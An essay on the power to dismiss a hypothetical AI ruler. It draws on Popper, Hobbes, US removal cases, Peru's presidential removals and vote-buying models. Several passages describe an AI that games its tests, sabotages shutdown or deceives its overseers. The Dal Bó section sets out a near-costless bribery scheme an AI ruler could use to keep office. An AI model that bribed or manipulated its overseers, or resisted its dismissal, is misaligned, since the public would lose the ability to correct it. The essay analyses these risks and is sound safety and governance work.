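# Capture of the Power to Dismiss an AI Ruler

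## What it means to be able to dismiss an AI ruler

An AI ruler is an AI system whose decisions bind a population as a government's do. It would set taxes, direct the police and allocate hospital budgets, and people would have to comply even if they disagreed. No country has one. The idea comes up in AI safety because some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans also expect it to end up governing them, whether or not anyone plans it. Such a ruler could do enormous damage if it were mistaken or ill-intentioned. An obvious safeguard is for humans to keep the power to dismiss it, but the people who hold that power may sell it, become too afraid to use it, or be deceived.

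Suppose an AI governs a country of ten million people. Nine people, the holders, each have a share of the power to dismiss it, and its rule ends if five of them agree. The number who must agree is called the threshold and is written k of n, which in this case is 5 of 9. The holders might be judges, elected delegates or a random sample of citizens, and the AI might be an excellent ruler or a terrible one. Nobody else can lawfully remove it, so anyone who wants to remove or keep it has a reason to influence the holders. Capture means gaining control over how holders use their power, whether by bribes, threats or manipulation.

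### Popper's question

The case for caring more about removing rulers than about selecting them comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who defended democracy against totalitarianism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that readers had still not grasped the book's central point. He argued that political theorists from Plato to Marx had all asked who should rule. Plato answered that the best should. Medieval Christians held that God ruled through human representatives, the English revolutionaries of 1648–49 proclaimed the divine right of the people, and Marx saw a choice between workers and capitalists. Popper wanted to drop this question and ask how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence".

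In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, Popper divided states into only two kinds, according to whether the people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. The two kinds are usually called democracies and dictatorships, though he did not think the words worth arguing over. By this test, Britain and Denmark are democracies although they have monarchs, and the German Democratic Republic was a dictatorship despite its name. Popper also rejected the doctrine of popular sovereignty, because he thought governments always rule.

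Popper had two arguments for the test. The first was that every method of choosing rulers, including popular votes, sometimes picks a bad one, and every method of dismissing them sometimes goes wrong too. He claimed only that nobody had yet invented anything better than majority dismissal, and expressly declined to claim that the majority would usually be right. He pointed to ostracism in ancient Athens, where citizens could banish someone as a precaution, without a trial or a finding of guilt. The second argument was that a government that voters can throw out has a strong reason to keep people content, and loses that reason once it becomes hard to oust.

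Plato's answer to "who should rule?" was philosopher kings, whose knowledge of the Forms (the perfect, unchanging patterns behind ordinary things) would keep them incorruptible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. The modern equivalent is to build the best possible AI and let it rule. An AI with reliably good values would be much the same sort of ruler, but it would be hard to know that you had one. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to have, the company attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to "overtly or subtly harmful values", to limited knowledge, or to a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions.

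A model with overtly harmful values would probably never come close to taking office, so the worry is models whose harmful values are harder to detect. An AI might behave well in testing because its values are good, because they differ from good ones only in situations the testers never thought of, or because it has worked out that it is being tested. Nobody can yet reliably tell these cases apart. It therefore seems wise to plan for having been wrong about the ruler, which is the purpose of Popper's question.

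Popper's incentive argument fits this case imperfectly because it assumes a ruler that wants to stay in office. An AI indifferent to dismissal would have no incentive to please the public, while an AI that cared would have a motive both to please the public and to improperly influence the nine people who could dismiss it. His test also looks weak when so few people hold the power. Popper had majority votes in mind, and he objected to dictators partly because even a benevolent one "would rob all others of their responsibility". In the country with nine holders, only those nine people keep any responsibility for who governs.

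His second class of state also includes both dictatorships that a revolt could topple and those that no revolt could. Human dictators need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can desert or strike. An AI that ran its own police drones and offices might not need them, in which case people could remove it only by peaceful means.

In November 2026 people in and around the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quoted the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that, given a godlike AI that people were satisfied was fully aligned (had the right values), "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees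 thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Mills also cited an earlier remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had just written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to say he held that view, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

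The heads of the companies disavow handover, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that this settles much. He thinks most of the companies know how unwelcome handover is but have no better plan, and the only alternative he considers no worse is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Teslo wondered how anyone could determine that such an AI was benevolent, and Alexander's condition requires a check only before the handover. If people wrongly concluded that the AI was benevolent, they would need a way to reverse the handover.

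### Dismissing, choosing, commanding, vetoing, switching off

The power to dismiss an AI ruler is the ability, in law and in fact, to end its rule without its consent. A constitutional clause does little if only the AI can open the doors to the data centres. A secret kill switch could stop the AI but would give nobody lawful authority, so the ministries might go on following the AI's last orders, or follow nobody's. The condition "without its consent" rules out arrangements in which the AI has to countersign its own dismissal or gets to judge whether the holders of the power have good enough grounds.

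The power to dismiss a ruler is separate from the power to choose one. The nine may have had no say in which AI took office if, for example, a founding assembly picked it. An electorate can also choose a ruler that it can't later remove, which raises the old puzzle of what to do if the people vote to establish a dictatorship. Popper replied that no majority, however large, should have the right to vote away the rule of law that lets people get rid of a government. On that view, an irrevocable handover to an AI would be wrong even if it were popular.

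Nor can the holders give orders. If five of the nine want a bridge, they can't instruct the AI to build it; they can only keep the AI or dismiss it. (Whether a standing threat of dismissal amounts to giving orders anyway is a harder question.)

A veto stops one decision and leaves the ruler in office, while dismissal removes the ruler altogether. Suppose the AI runs the hospitals superbly and then cuts pensions in a way that seven holders think cruel. With a veto they would block the cut, but if they can only dismiss the AI, they have to weigh the pensions against the hospitals and everything else, and they will reasonably put up with a lot. A veto is not much use, though, against a ruler that makes a hundred thousand decisions a day, each tolerable, that add up to something bad.

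An AI's rule ends when its standing decisions lose their force or, more practically, when somebody else has both the authority and the means to revise them. A country could have a working off switch and still be unable to revise those decisions, though the switch is probably the easiest thing to mistake for the power to dismiss. If the holders of that power vote to dismiss the AI and engineers shut it down at noon, then at one o'clock the tax code it wrote is still law. Benefit offices still use its scoring rules, the police chiefs it appointed are still in office, and smaller AI systems are still carrying out its instructions. Popper saw a similar problem in human government, remarking that bureaucrats rule as well as governments and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to make them accountable.

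### The five steps of correction

People may remove a bad ruler too late, or end up with a worse one. They presumably want the power to dismiss to give them meaningful correction, which means recognising a bad ruler, removing it and putting something better in its place before the harm becomes irreversible. Meaningful correction takes five steps.

1. Someone notices the error.
2. Enough holders decide to dismiss.
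3. The decision takes effect.
4. A better successor takes over.
5. All of this happens in time.

Popper was fairly optimistic that people would notice when a government was ruling badly. He liked a saying of Pericles, the Athenian statesman, that few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge one, and he thought that people who had felt the effects of a government's term were at least somewhat qualified to judge it. People can judge the price of bread this way, but it is harder for them to judge a policy whose effects arrive in thirty years, or a ruler that understands the economy far better than they do and also compiles the statistics they would judge it by. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If that happened, the nine could still have the power to dismiss the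 ruler but not know when to use it.

A single holder who notices the error can't dismiss the AI, since five must agree. Popper criticized proportional representation because he thought that when several parties share a government, voters can't blame any of them for its failures, and election day stops being a day of judgement. An AI that governed through human ministers, or left some matters to local councils, could blur responsibility in the same way and make it harder for the holders to agree. They would argue over whether a failed harvest was the AI's fault or the agriculture ministry's.

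Then someone has to revoke the passwords, tell the army whom to obey and halt the automated systems. At this point it matters a great deal whether the AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. A corrigible AI may voice disagreement and decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it doesn't deceive the people correcting it, hide copies of itself or sabotage its off switch. Mills reported that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

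Corrigibility and good values are in tension, because an AI that was confident it was doing good would seem to have a reason to carry on. The main reply is that a well-meaning AI and a subtly bad one could be equally confident. As long as humans can't verify which one they are dealing with, an AI with good values would not adopt a policy of resisting correction.

For an AI ruler, corrigibility would make the third step nearly easy but would not do much for the second, because a perfectly corrigible AI steps down for five bribed holders as readily as for five honest ones. The more corrigible the ruler is, the more depends on the nine holders. One could ask the AI to check whether the votes were legitimate before complying, but that would give it a say in its own dismissal.

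Dismissing an AI ruler also requires a successor, which is easy to overlook. Popper wanted a strong opposition party because without one voters often let a bad government carry on, believing that "nothing else will be any better". He also warned that the English revolution against the king in 1648–49 led straight to the dictatorship of Oliver Cromwell. A country that an AI has governed for twenty years may have no opposition, and the people who once knew how to run the tax office will have retired. An earlier version of the same AI might share its flaw, and a rival company's AI would bring back the original problem of unverifiable values. Someone who holds the power to dismiss the AI but sees no decent replacement has a defensible reason to keep a ruler they believe is bad.

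How quickly an AI ruler must be dismissed depends on the harm it is doing. The state can refund an unjust tax, so waiting a year to dismiss the AI that imposed it causes financial loss and some misery. Delay is more dangerous if the ruler starts a war or makes itself harder to remove. According to Castro, Amodei worries that if AI builds new generations of AI with too little supervision, capabilities could advance faster than humans can control or adapt to. If a ruler upgraded itself that quickly, the nine might finish deliberating about a version that had already been replaced.

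Correction needs all five steps to succeed, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 0.9 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A reform that made one step certain would raise the total to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But if the same reform cut another step's chance from 0.9 to 0.8, the total would be about 0.58, slightly worse than with no reform. Measures against capture can easily involve this trade-off, since much of what makes holders of the dismissal power hard to corrupt also makes them slow.

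### Misuse, capture, and the two ways to fail

One danger is that the holders use their power to dismiss the AI for their own gain, even though nobody has corrupted them. Suppose five of the nine come from the coast and tell the AI they will vote it out unless the new port goes to their towns. Popper saw something similar in coalition governments, where a small party that can topple the government at any moment has influence far beyond its share of the vote.

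The other danger is that someone else gets control of the holders. A mining company might pay them, a foreign intelligence service might threaten their children, or the AI itself might give them a flattering account of its record. The nine may be decent people who don't want power for themselves. It helps to distinguish misuse from capture because choosing honest, public-spirited holders is a fair defence against self-dealing, but threats and lies work on honest people too. Some remedies for one make the other worse. For example, keeping the names of the nine secret would make them harder for outsiders to reach, but would also let them enrich themselves unobserved.

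Either danger can lead to wrongful dismissal, the removal of a ruler that was governing well, or to blocked dismissal, the failure to remove a ruler that should have gone. The mining company might buy votes to get rid of an AI that enforces pollution limits, or to protect one that doesn't. If dismissal takes 5 of 9 votes, the company needs five holders for either purpose, since the other four can't dismiss the AI on their own. Honest mistakes can also produce both failures, and so can the rules. In the Der Spiegel essay, Popper described how, under proportional representation, a governing party that has lost its majority can take on a small partner, so that the leader whom voters meant to dismiss stays in power.

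A wrongful dismissal is in one respect much easier to bring about than a correction, because it requires only the second and third steps, which are five votes and an order that takes effect. Nobody has to identify a real problem, find a good successor or meet a deadline.

It is less clear which failure is worse. Popper wanted to keep bad rulers from doing too much harm, which suggests that blocked dismissal is worse. This seems right as a default for AI as well, because a country that dismisses a good ruler by mistake can often reinstate it, while a country stuck with a bad one may not get another chance to dismiss it. But a wrongful dismissal in the middle of an epidemic could cost lives that reinstatement would not bring back. And if the people who arranged the dismissal install an AI of their own, the country has a bad ruler and at least five holders who already answer to those people.

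## Does whoever can dismiss the ruler become the ruler?

If five people can end an AI's rule whenever they like, it is natural to suspect that they are the ones in charge. The AI signs the orders, but it knows what will happen if the five dislike them. As an argument, the suspicion runs:

1. The ruler wants to stay in office.
2. The holder can end its rule.
3. So the ruler must do what the holder wants.
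4. So the holder rules.

"The holder" here is one person, or a group that acts as one. The conclusion is that the holder is the effective sovereign, the one whose wishes the ruler must in practice follow, whatever the law says. If the argument is sound, a country that lets nine people dismiss its AI by majority vote has set up rule by any five of them, with the AI as their civil service, rather than a safeguard on rule by AI. A mining company that captured five of them would then control the whole government, not just have a say in who leads it.

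### Hobbes's kings and the Comptroller General

The classic statement of the view that whoever can remove a ruler holds the real power comes from the English philosopher Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, his 1651 defence of absolute government. He wrote that a king "whose power is limited is not superior" to whoever can limit it, and that someone who is not superior is not sovereign. His example was Sparta, where the kings led the armies but the ephors, a board of five magistrates, were sovereign.

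Hobbes argued directly from the power to limit a king to the conclusion that the king is not supreme, without assuming that kings want to keep their thrones. That makes his version harder to refute, but it also proves less. It establishes that the ephors ranked above the kings but not who planned the campaigns, since a person can answer to a board for thirty years and still make nearly all the decisions.

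In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court treated the power to remove an officer as a power to control him. A law to eliminate the budget deficit required the President to order spending cuts worked out by the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. The President appointed the Comptroller General, but Congress could remove him for causes such as "inefficiency". The Court struck the arrangement down because it gave Congress control over carrying out the law. It adopted a lower court's reasoning that an officer, once appointed, must "fear and, in the performance of his functions, obey" only the authority that can remove him.

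The Supreme Court held that the officer's presumed wish to avoid removal by pleasing Congress was enough to create a "here-and-now subservience", rejecting the argument of the law's defenders that it was too early to worry about a power Congress had not used. On this view, the nine holders would never need to vote, or even say what they wanted, because the AI would work it out.

Two of the justices doubted that the power of removal mattered so much. John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result for other reasons, found no evidence that Congress had ever removed a Comptroller General over policy, or threatened to. Congress needed either the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses to remove one, and Byron White, who dissented, thought the second was harder to get than an impeachment and conviction. He added that Congress could cut the Comptroller General's salary, staff and budget,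 or abolish the post, by ordinary legislation. If White was right, the effective sovereign behind an AI ruler may be whoever supplies its electricity and chips rather than whoever can dismiss it.

### Is removal enough for control?

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether a president who can fire officials controls them. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, without giving one of the reasons listed in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that deputies are truly subordinate only if their chief can remove them at will. The principle has limits, since the justices refused on the same day to let the President fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member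 but not Fed director*.

*Removal* (Rao 2014) is a well-known defence of this position. Neomi Rao, then a law professor, is now a judge and sided with the President at an earlier stage of the Slaughter case. She argued that removal at will is both necessary and sufficient for presidential control, because whoever controls removal "commands the subordinate's loyalty". But she meant that it was constitutionally sufficient. She conceded that removal has an uncertain connection to actual control and offers only the "possibility of control". Firing people hurts a president politically, and officials who notice that it seldom happens may feel free to resist.

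Harrison, in *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power*, agrees with Rao that the President must be in charge, but treats removal as one tool among several. A president could instead be authorized to give binding orders, with punishments for disobedience, or to exercise an official's legal powers directly. Harrison also uses history to show that the threat of dismissal sometimes achieves little. For two years, President James Madison kept a Secretary of State he thought incompetent, because the man's brother belonged to a pivotal group of senators. He forced out his Secretary of War only after the British had burned the Capitol and the White House.

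Some officials would rather lose their jobs than obey. In 1833 Andrew Jackson's Treasury Secretary, William Duane, refused to take the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His Attorney General resigned, and the deputy refused and left office the same night. The threat of dismissal did not sway these officials, but both presidents got their way by replacing them. Jackson replaced Duane with Roger Taney, who moved the deposits, and Robert Bork, the next official in line at the Justice Department, fired the prosecutor.

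Rao and Harrison disagree more about what the Constitution requires than about how officials behave. Harrison's account is more useful for understanding an AI ruler, because people who hold only the power to dismiss it lack the other tools he describes. They have the threat of dismissal and whatever influence they can exert over the choice of successor.

### What the threat is worth

A threat to dismiss works only if the ruler expects the holder to carry it out, and a sensible holder will do so only if dismissal would leave them better off. Suppose a holder scores governments from 0 to 100, where 100 means getting everything they want. They score the likely successor at 70, but the disruption and risk of dismissing the present ruler would take away 20 points. Dismissal would therefore leave them with 50, so a ruler that gives them 50 is safe. The holder may demand 90, but the ruler can offer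 51 and point out that the holder would do worse by refusing.

In general, if the successor is worth *s* to the holder and the holder would lose *c* by dismissing the ruler, the ruler has to provide *s* − *c* to stay in office. Suppose the successor is worth 70, but the AI has become indispensable because nobody else knows how to run the power grid, the payment system and the hospital rotas. If the holder would lose 65 by dismissing it, the AI need offer only 70 − 65 = 5. If that loss rose above 70, the AI could offer nothing and stay in office. The constitution is unchanged and the holder can still end the AI's rule with a vote, but the holder has almost no control over the AI.

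This seems to be the most serious problem with the inference from "can dismiss" to "rules". It is also not very comforting, because the losses that dismissal would cause keep the holder from correcting a bad ruler as well as from becoming sovereign. Those losses tend to grow even if nobody plots to increase them, because each service the AI takes over by doing the job better adds a little to what the country would lose without it.

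The formula probably understates the threat in some cases. A holder who expects to deal with many rulers might dismiss one at a loss so that later rulers offer more. Dismissing a ruler that provides 60 leaves the holder 10 worse off today, which is a small loss if later rulers then provide 80. This requires a holder who will be around for a long time and has a consistent policy. A ruler that doesn't know how much the holder would lose by dismissing it may also offer extra to be safe, though an AI that could estimate this loss accurately would have less need to.

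Even a score of 50 gives the holder some protection, because it limits how badly the ruler can treat them. Popper's incentive argument, that a government voters can throw out must keep them content, relies on the whole electorate having this kind of protection. When only nine people can dismiss the ruler, the other ten million are protected only if those nine want the same things for the country as they do.

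### Naming the successor

A holder who also chooses the next ruler is in a much stronger position, because they can pick a successor worth, say, 95 to them instead of accepting whichever one the system produces. If they lose 20 by dismissing the present ruler, it now has to provide 75 to avoid dismissal, up from 50. If a smooth handover reduces that loss to 5, it has to provide 90. As the successor's value approaches 100 and the loss approaches zero, the holder gets nearly everything they want, and it is fair to call them the ruler.

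Hobbes treated the right to choose a successor as a mark of sovereignty. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he gave monarchs the right to leave the throne to anyone they liked, even a foreign king. He also thought that if somebody else had the right to choose the next king, they had been sovereign all along. Harrison makes the point in practical terms, saying that removal is useful because it "paves the way for a new appointment".

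The power to dismiss human officials is limited by the available replacements. As Harrison puts it, every individual is a package of views, abilities and loyalties, so a president who wants a competent defence secretary may have to accept one with inconvenient opinions. Someone who could dismiss an AI ruler and commission its successor might come closer to getting exactly what they wanted, because they could have the successor trained to their taste and test copies before the vote. They might still be wrong about its values, which are hard to verify in any AI, but they would have far more choice than Jackson had when he was looking for a Treasury Secretary.

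The obvious response is to let one body dismiss the AI and another choose its replacement. The dismissers then can't be sure who will replace the AI, which makes dismissal less useful for extortion but also makes them hesitate to remove a bad ruler. In Germany, by contrast, parliament can vote out a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, which avoids a vacuum but gives parliament both powers. A country will prefer the German rule if it worries more about having no decent successor than about its dismissers taking over.

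### A ruler that doesn't mind going

The cases so far involve a ruler that wants to stay in power. A standard reason to expect this of an AI is that almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning can apply to a ruler with a public-spirited goal, such as ending child poverty.

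A corrigible AI would not obey the people who can dismiss it just to keep its position. If five holders of that power threatened to dismiss it unless it sent the new port to their towns, it could decline and let them vote. They could not become the real rulers by making it fear dismissal. But the AI would have to be indifferent to what came after it as well as to its own survival. If it didn't mind leaving but did mind a worse successor, the holders could still use the threat to bargain for the port.

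Replacement would still work just as well. The five could dismiss each AI that refused them until they reached one that agreed, without needing to frighten any of the AIs. A ruler's indifference to dismissal therefore protects the country against holders who can only threaten, but does little once they can also choose the successor.

Conitzer's own proposal goes further than indifference by giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe in case it turns out to be more capable than its makers expected. The AI would work inside a deliberately weak inner barrier, surrounded by the strongest outer barrier its makers could build, with an off switch between the two. Any ability that would make the AI dangerous, such as skill at manipulating people, should also let it get through the inner barrier and switch itself off. An AI too weak to get through would turn to its second goal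 of being helpful. In another version, the AI's only goal is to be shut down, and people promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job.

Conitzer wrote about containing AI systems, not about governments, but the version with the promise reverses the sovereignty argument. The ruler now wants to leave, so dismissal is a reward, and the holder's power over it comes from being able to keep it in office. The AI may have reason to doubt the promise, though. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the AI has governed so well that it is worth 80 to the holder. Keeping the promise would leave the holder with 50, so they would be tempted to break it. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to go on "reaping the benefits" of an AI they ought to shut down. A badly behaved AI worth 30 could be much more confident of dismissal, so an AI that wants to leave might learn to govern badly.

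The failsafe also has a drawback that matters more for a government than for a laboratory. Conitzer describes a country or company that comes to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for its survival, until one day the AI reaches the switch. If that AI were the ruler, it would in effect have dismissed itself, with no successor ready and without anyone having decided that it should go.

### Popper's reply, and the question that returns

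Popper would have objected to the search for a sovereign, because he argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that no political power is ever unchecked. Even a tyrant depends on a secret police, henchmen and executioners. The nine holders likewise depend on the guards at the data centre, the engineers who would carry out their decision, and a public that might not accept it. If depending on someone's cooperation makes that person your ruler, then the engineers rule the nine, and the engineers' families may rule the engineers. It is more sensible to say that several groups have some power over one another and that none of them is sovereign.

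*Never Ask Who Should Rule* (1989), an article on Popper's political theory, defends sovereignty by arguing that the idea can be about legitimacy, or where rightful power comes from. In that case, it makes no difference that real tyrants need henchmen. The article also defends talk of limited sovereignty, because nobody finds limited freedom or limited tolerance meaningless. But it criticises theories that divide sovereignty among several owners, and cites the historian F. H. Hinsley's judgement that such compromises failed to prevent the English Civil War.

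For an AI ruler, sovereignty is probably best treated as a matter of degree. A holder of the dismissal power who can extract 50 is partly sovereign, while one who can extract only 5 is hardly sovereign. This fits Popper's idea of mutual dependence better than it fits Hobbes, who wanted a single answer to the question of who is sovereign.

Popper advised asking how to get rid of bad rulers instead of who should rule, but this raises the similar question of who should have the power to dismiss them. That question is easy to overlook in a country with universal suffrage, where the familiar answer is the voters, but hard to overlook when the answer is nine named people. A ruler shielded from one group that could dismiss it can also still answer to another. In the Slaughter case, the Supreme Court remarked that freeing an agency from the President often produces only an "increased subservience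 to congressional direction".

Deciding who should be able to dismiss the ruler is easier than deciding who should rule, because judging a government takes less skill than running one. If the people with the power to dismiss have no influence over who rules next, they can do much less harm than a bad ruler can. But the people best placed to exploit that power will have views on who should hold it, and Popper's criterion gives no guidance on how to keep them out.

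### Playing the holders off against one another

The calculation that gave the holder 50 assumed a single holder. In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn modeled what happens when many people share the power to dismiss.

He began with a single voter. In each term the officeholder sees the conditions and then decides how hard to work. The voter can't observe the effort or the conditions, only the result, which depends on both. So the voter sets a standard and re-elects the officeholder if the result meets it. The officeholder coasts if the standard is very low, and gives up in poor conditions if it is very high, because no realistic effort would then be enough. The best standard is between these extremes, and it gives the voter real but incomplete control.

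The holders have much less control over the AI when there are many of them and each cares only about their own share. Suppose the AI has 90 million to spend on local projects and needs the support of five of the nine holders. It promises 18 million to each of five holders' towns and nothing to the other four. A holder from one of those four towns offers to support the AI for 10 million. The AI drops one of the original five, who then offers to come back for 5 million. The bidding continues until the holders are supporting the AI for almost nothing, and it can spend the money as it likes even though each of them still has a vote.

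Spreading the power among more people therefore does weaken the holders, which is welcome if the fear is that they will become the real government. But it also makes them less able to correct the AI, because an AI that can win five votes with small favors can govern badly and stay in power. Ferejohn's solution was for voters to judge the officeholder by how the whole country is doing. If all nine holders looked at national child mortality and ignored their own towns, the AI would have nothing to trade with, and they would regain roughly the control that a single voter has. This would be hard to sustain, because any one of them would gain by quietly accepting a port for their town.

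### Peru

Peru is a good test case, because its Congress has been able to dismiss presidents almost at will. The constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity" and doesn't define the phrase. The drafters of the American constitution rejected similarly loose wording. Madison objected to allowing impeachment for "maladministration" because so vague a term would mean "a tenure during pleasure of the Senate", as the Supreme Court recalled in the Comptroller General's case. A Peruvian president's main protection is that removal requires the votes of two-thirds of Congress, or 87 of its 130 members.

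Pedro Pablo Kuczynski's case fits the sovereignty argument fairly well. In December 2017 Congress fell just short of removing him, after a faction of the largest opposition party abstained. Three days later he pardoned the imprisoned former president Alberto Fujimori, whose son led that faction. Kuczynski denied that there was a deal, but the pardon looked very much like part of one. The concession went to a handful of pivotal members and not to Congress as a whole, as Ferejohn's model would predict. Kuczynski still resigned the following March, on the eve of another vote on his removal.

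When President Pedro Castillo of Peru faced a third attempt to remove him, in December 2022, he announced that he was dissolving Congress. The army and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him within hours. A ruler threatened with dismissal can attack those who hold the power to dismiss it instead of obeying them. Castillo failed because he needed soldiers, and an AI ruler might not need them.

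His vice-president, Dina Boluarte, took over. She had no party of her own in Congress and became extremely unpopular, yet Congress kept her for almost three years. In October 2025, amid anger about violent crime and with elections six months away, more than 120 members voted to remove her for moral incapacity. She had no vice-president, so the presidency passed to José Jerí, the head of Congress. Congress elects its own head, so in practice it could now choose a president's successor as well as dismiss the president.

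Jerí had been president for four months when Congress voted him out in February 2026, by 75 to 24, after reports of undisclosed meetings with a Chinese businessman. The vote was 12 short of the two-thirds needed to remove a president for moral incapacity. His opponents got around that requirement, the one serious protection a president has, by arguing that he was still only the head of Congress, standing in as president. A simple majority can censure the head of Congress. The next day Congress elected José María Balcázar as its new head, which made him Peru's eighth president in less than ten years.

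Peru's Congress had a good deal of power, but much of it had nothing to do with its ability to dismiss the president. A bare majority of its members can override a veto, so they could pass laws the president opposed without threatening dismissal. In other areas Congress had less control than one would expect if the sovereignty argument were right. The constitution bars its members from proposing new spending, and ministers went on running the ministries. The members also belonged to about a dozen parties. These parties could agree that a president should go without agreeing on what the next one should do, which left the next president with no settled wishes to follow.

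The removals are also evidence against rule by Congress. If fear of dismissal had made presidents obey, Congress would seldom have needed to dismiss them. Before October 2025, Congress seems to have obstructed presidents and extracted some favours rather than ruled. Afterwards it came closer to ruling, since it chose two presidents in a row, but it removed the first after four months, which suggests he did not reliably serve it. There is also little sign that the country was better governed as a result. Crime, which had helped to bring down Boluarte, was still a leading complaint when Jerí fell.

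The 2026 elections gave Peru an elected president again and restored the Senate, which the country had lacked since 1992. They also changed who benefits from a dismissal. An elected president has vice-presidents, who come before the leaders of Congress in the line of succession, so legislators who wanted to make one of their own president would now have to remove the vice-presidents too.

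## Bribing and threatening the people who hold the power

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó found that a clever briber could capture a power shared among several people for almost nothing. Simple bribes would cost far more. Suppose the AI is a bad ruler, and keeping it would harm each of the nine holders as much as losing $100,000. Dismissing it takes five votes, so someone who wanted to protect it could pay five holders a little over $100,000 each to vote to keep it. The total would be a little over $500,000, five times the bribe needed if one person alone could dismiss the AI.

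The briber might be the AI or a company that prospers under its rule. A corrigible AI would not bribe the people who can dismiss it, but its corrigibility would not stop the company from bribing them.

### A bribe that never falls due

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2000) imagined three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build houses on it. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and the sale would hurt all three equally, so we would expect them to refuse. Before the vote, she offers each neighbour slightly more than their loss from the sale, to be paid only if that neighbour and exactly one other vote yes.

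Each neighbour's vote changes the outcome only if the other two split, and in that case the payment for voting yes more than covers the loss. Voting yes is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. But with three votes in favour, no single vote was decisive, so the developer gets her land without owing anyone a payment.

In two of the three cases the neighbours are indifferent, so the scheme looks fragile. In a later version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004) removed the indifference by paying an extra penny for any yes vote. For the nine holders, the offer would be $100,001 for a decisive vote to keep the AI and $1 for any other vote to keep it.

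| How many of the other eight vote to keep the AI | Result for a holder who votes to keep it | Result for a holder who votes to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer (it goes either way) | +$1 | $0 |
| Exactly four (this vote decides) | −$100,000 + $100,001 = +$1 | $0 |
| Five or more (it stays either way) | −$100,000 + $1 = −$99,999 | −$100,000 |

In every row, each voter is a dollar better off voting to keep the AI. So all nine vote to keep it, even though they all want it gone, and the briber pays $9. Bribing one person who held the power alone would have cost over $100,000.

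Meeting the night before and agreeing to dismiss the AI doesn't help the nine, because each is still a dollar better off breaking the agreement when they vote, whatever the others do. Dal Bó described the attitude as "if I don't do it then someone else will". High salaries wouldn't help much either. A lone regulator who stands to lose a good salary for approving a bad project will want at least that much as a bribe. But if all the members of a committee lose their jobs when a bad project passes, a member can save the salary only by casting the decisive vote against it, and the briber has promised to cover the loss in exactly that case.

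The voting record may not reveal the scheme either. The briber could make the offer to only six holders and let the other three vote as they like. The result could then be 6 to 3, which looks like an honest disagreement, and still no single vote would be decisive. A mining company could use the same method in reverse to remove an AI that was governing well.

The scheme works only if the holders believe the briber is able and willing to pay what it promised, which would be just over $500,000 if the vote came out at 5 to 4. Dal Bó pointed out that a briber with a reputation for wealth can therefore spend less. He also assumed that bribers keep their word because they expect to face many committees over the years. An AI that controls the treasury and intends to stay in office fits both conditions. A rival briber would spoil the scheme, but even a small cost of entry could keep rivals out.

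### Hiding the votes

Dal Bó (2007) called it a key condition that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Under a secret ballot the briber learns only whether the AI stayed, so it can pay only for that result. It has to pay five holders just over $100,000 each to make them prefer that the AI stay, and this time it has to hand over the money. In general, buying a majority of *N* members costs (*N* + 1)/2 times what one member would lose. Secrecy therefore raises the cost back to about $500,000, the common-sense estimate from the start. That might deter a mining company, but it would be a tiny expense for an AI with a national budget.

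A secret ballot does not always prevent vote buying. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* describes a model in which a local broker makes future bribes depend on whether her candidate's total reaches a set number. This can get bribed voters to vote as agreed without anyone seeing their ballots, if results for small groups are available. Nine holders are a very small group, so it would be safer to announce only whether the AI stays, and not the count.

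A briber can also see who stayed away, even when the ballot is secret. Morgan and Vardy (2012), in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, found that under a secret ballot it pays to bribe lukewarm opponents to stay at home. If dismissal takes five of the nine votes, the AI is as safe with five holders absent as with five voting to keep it. To prevent this, the rules would have to make all nine attend and cast a ballot.

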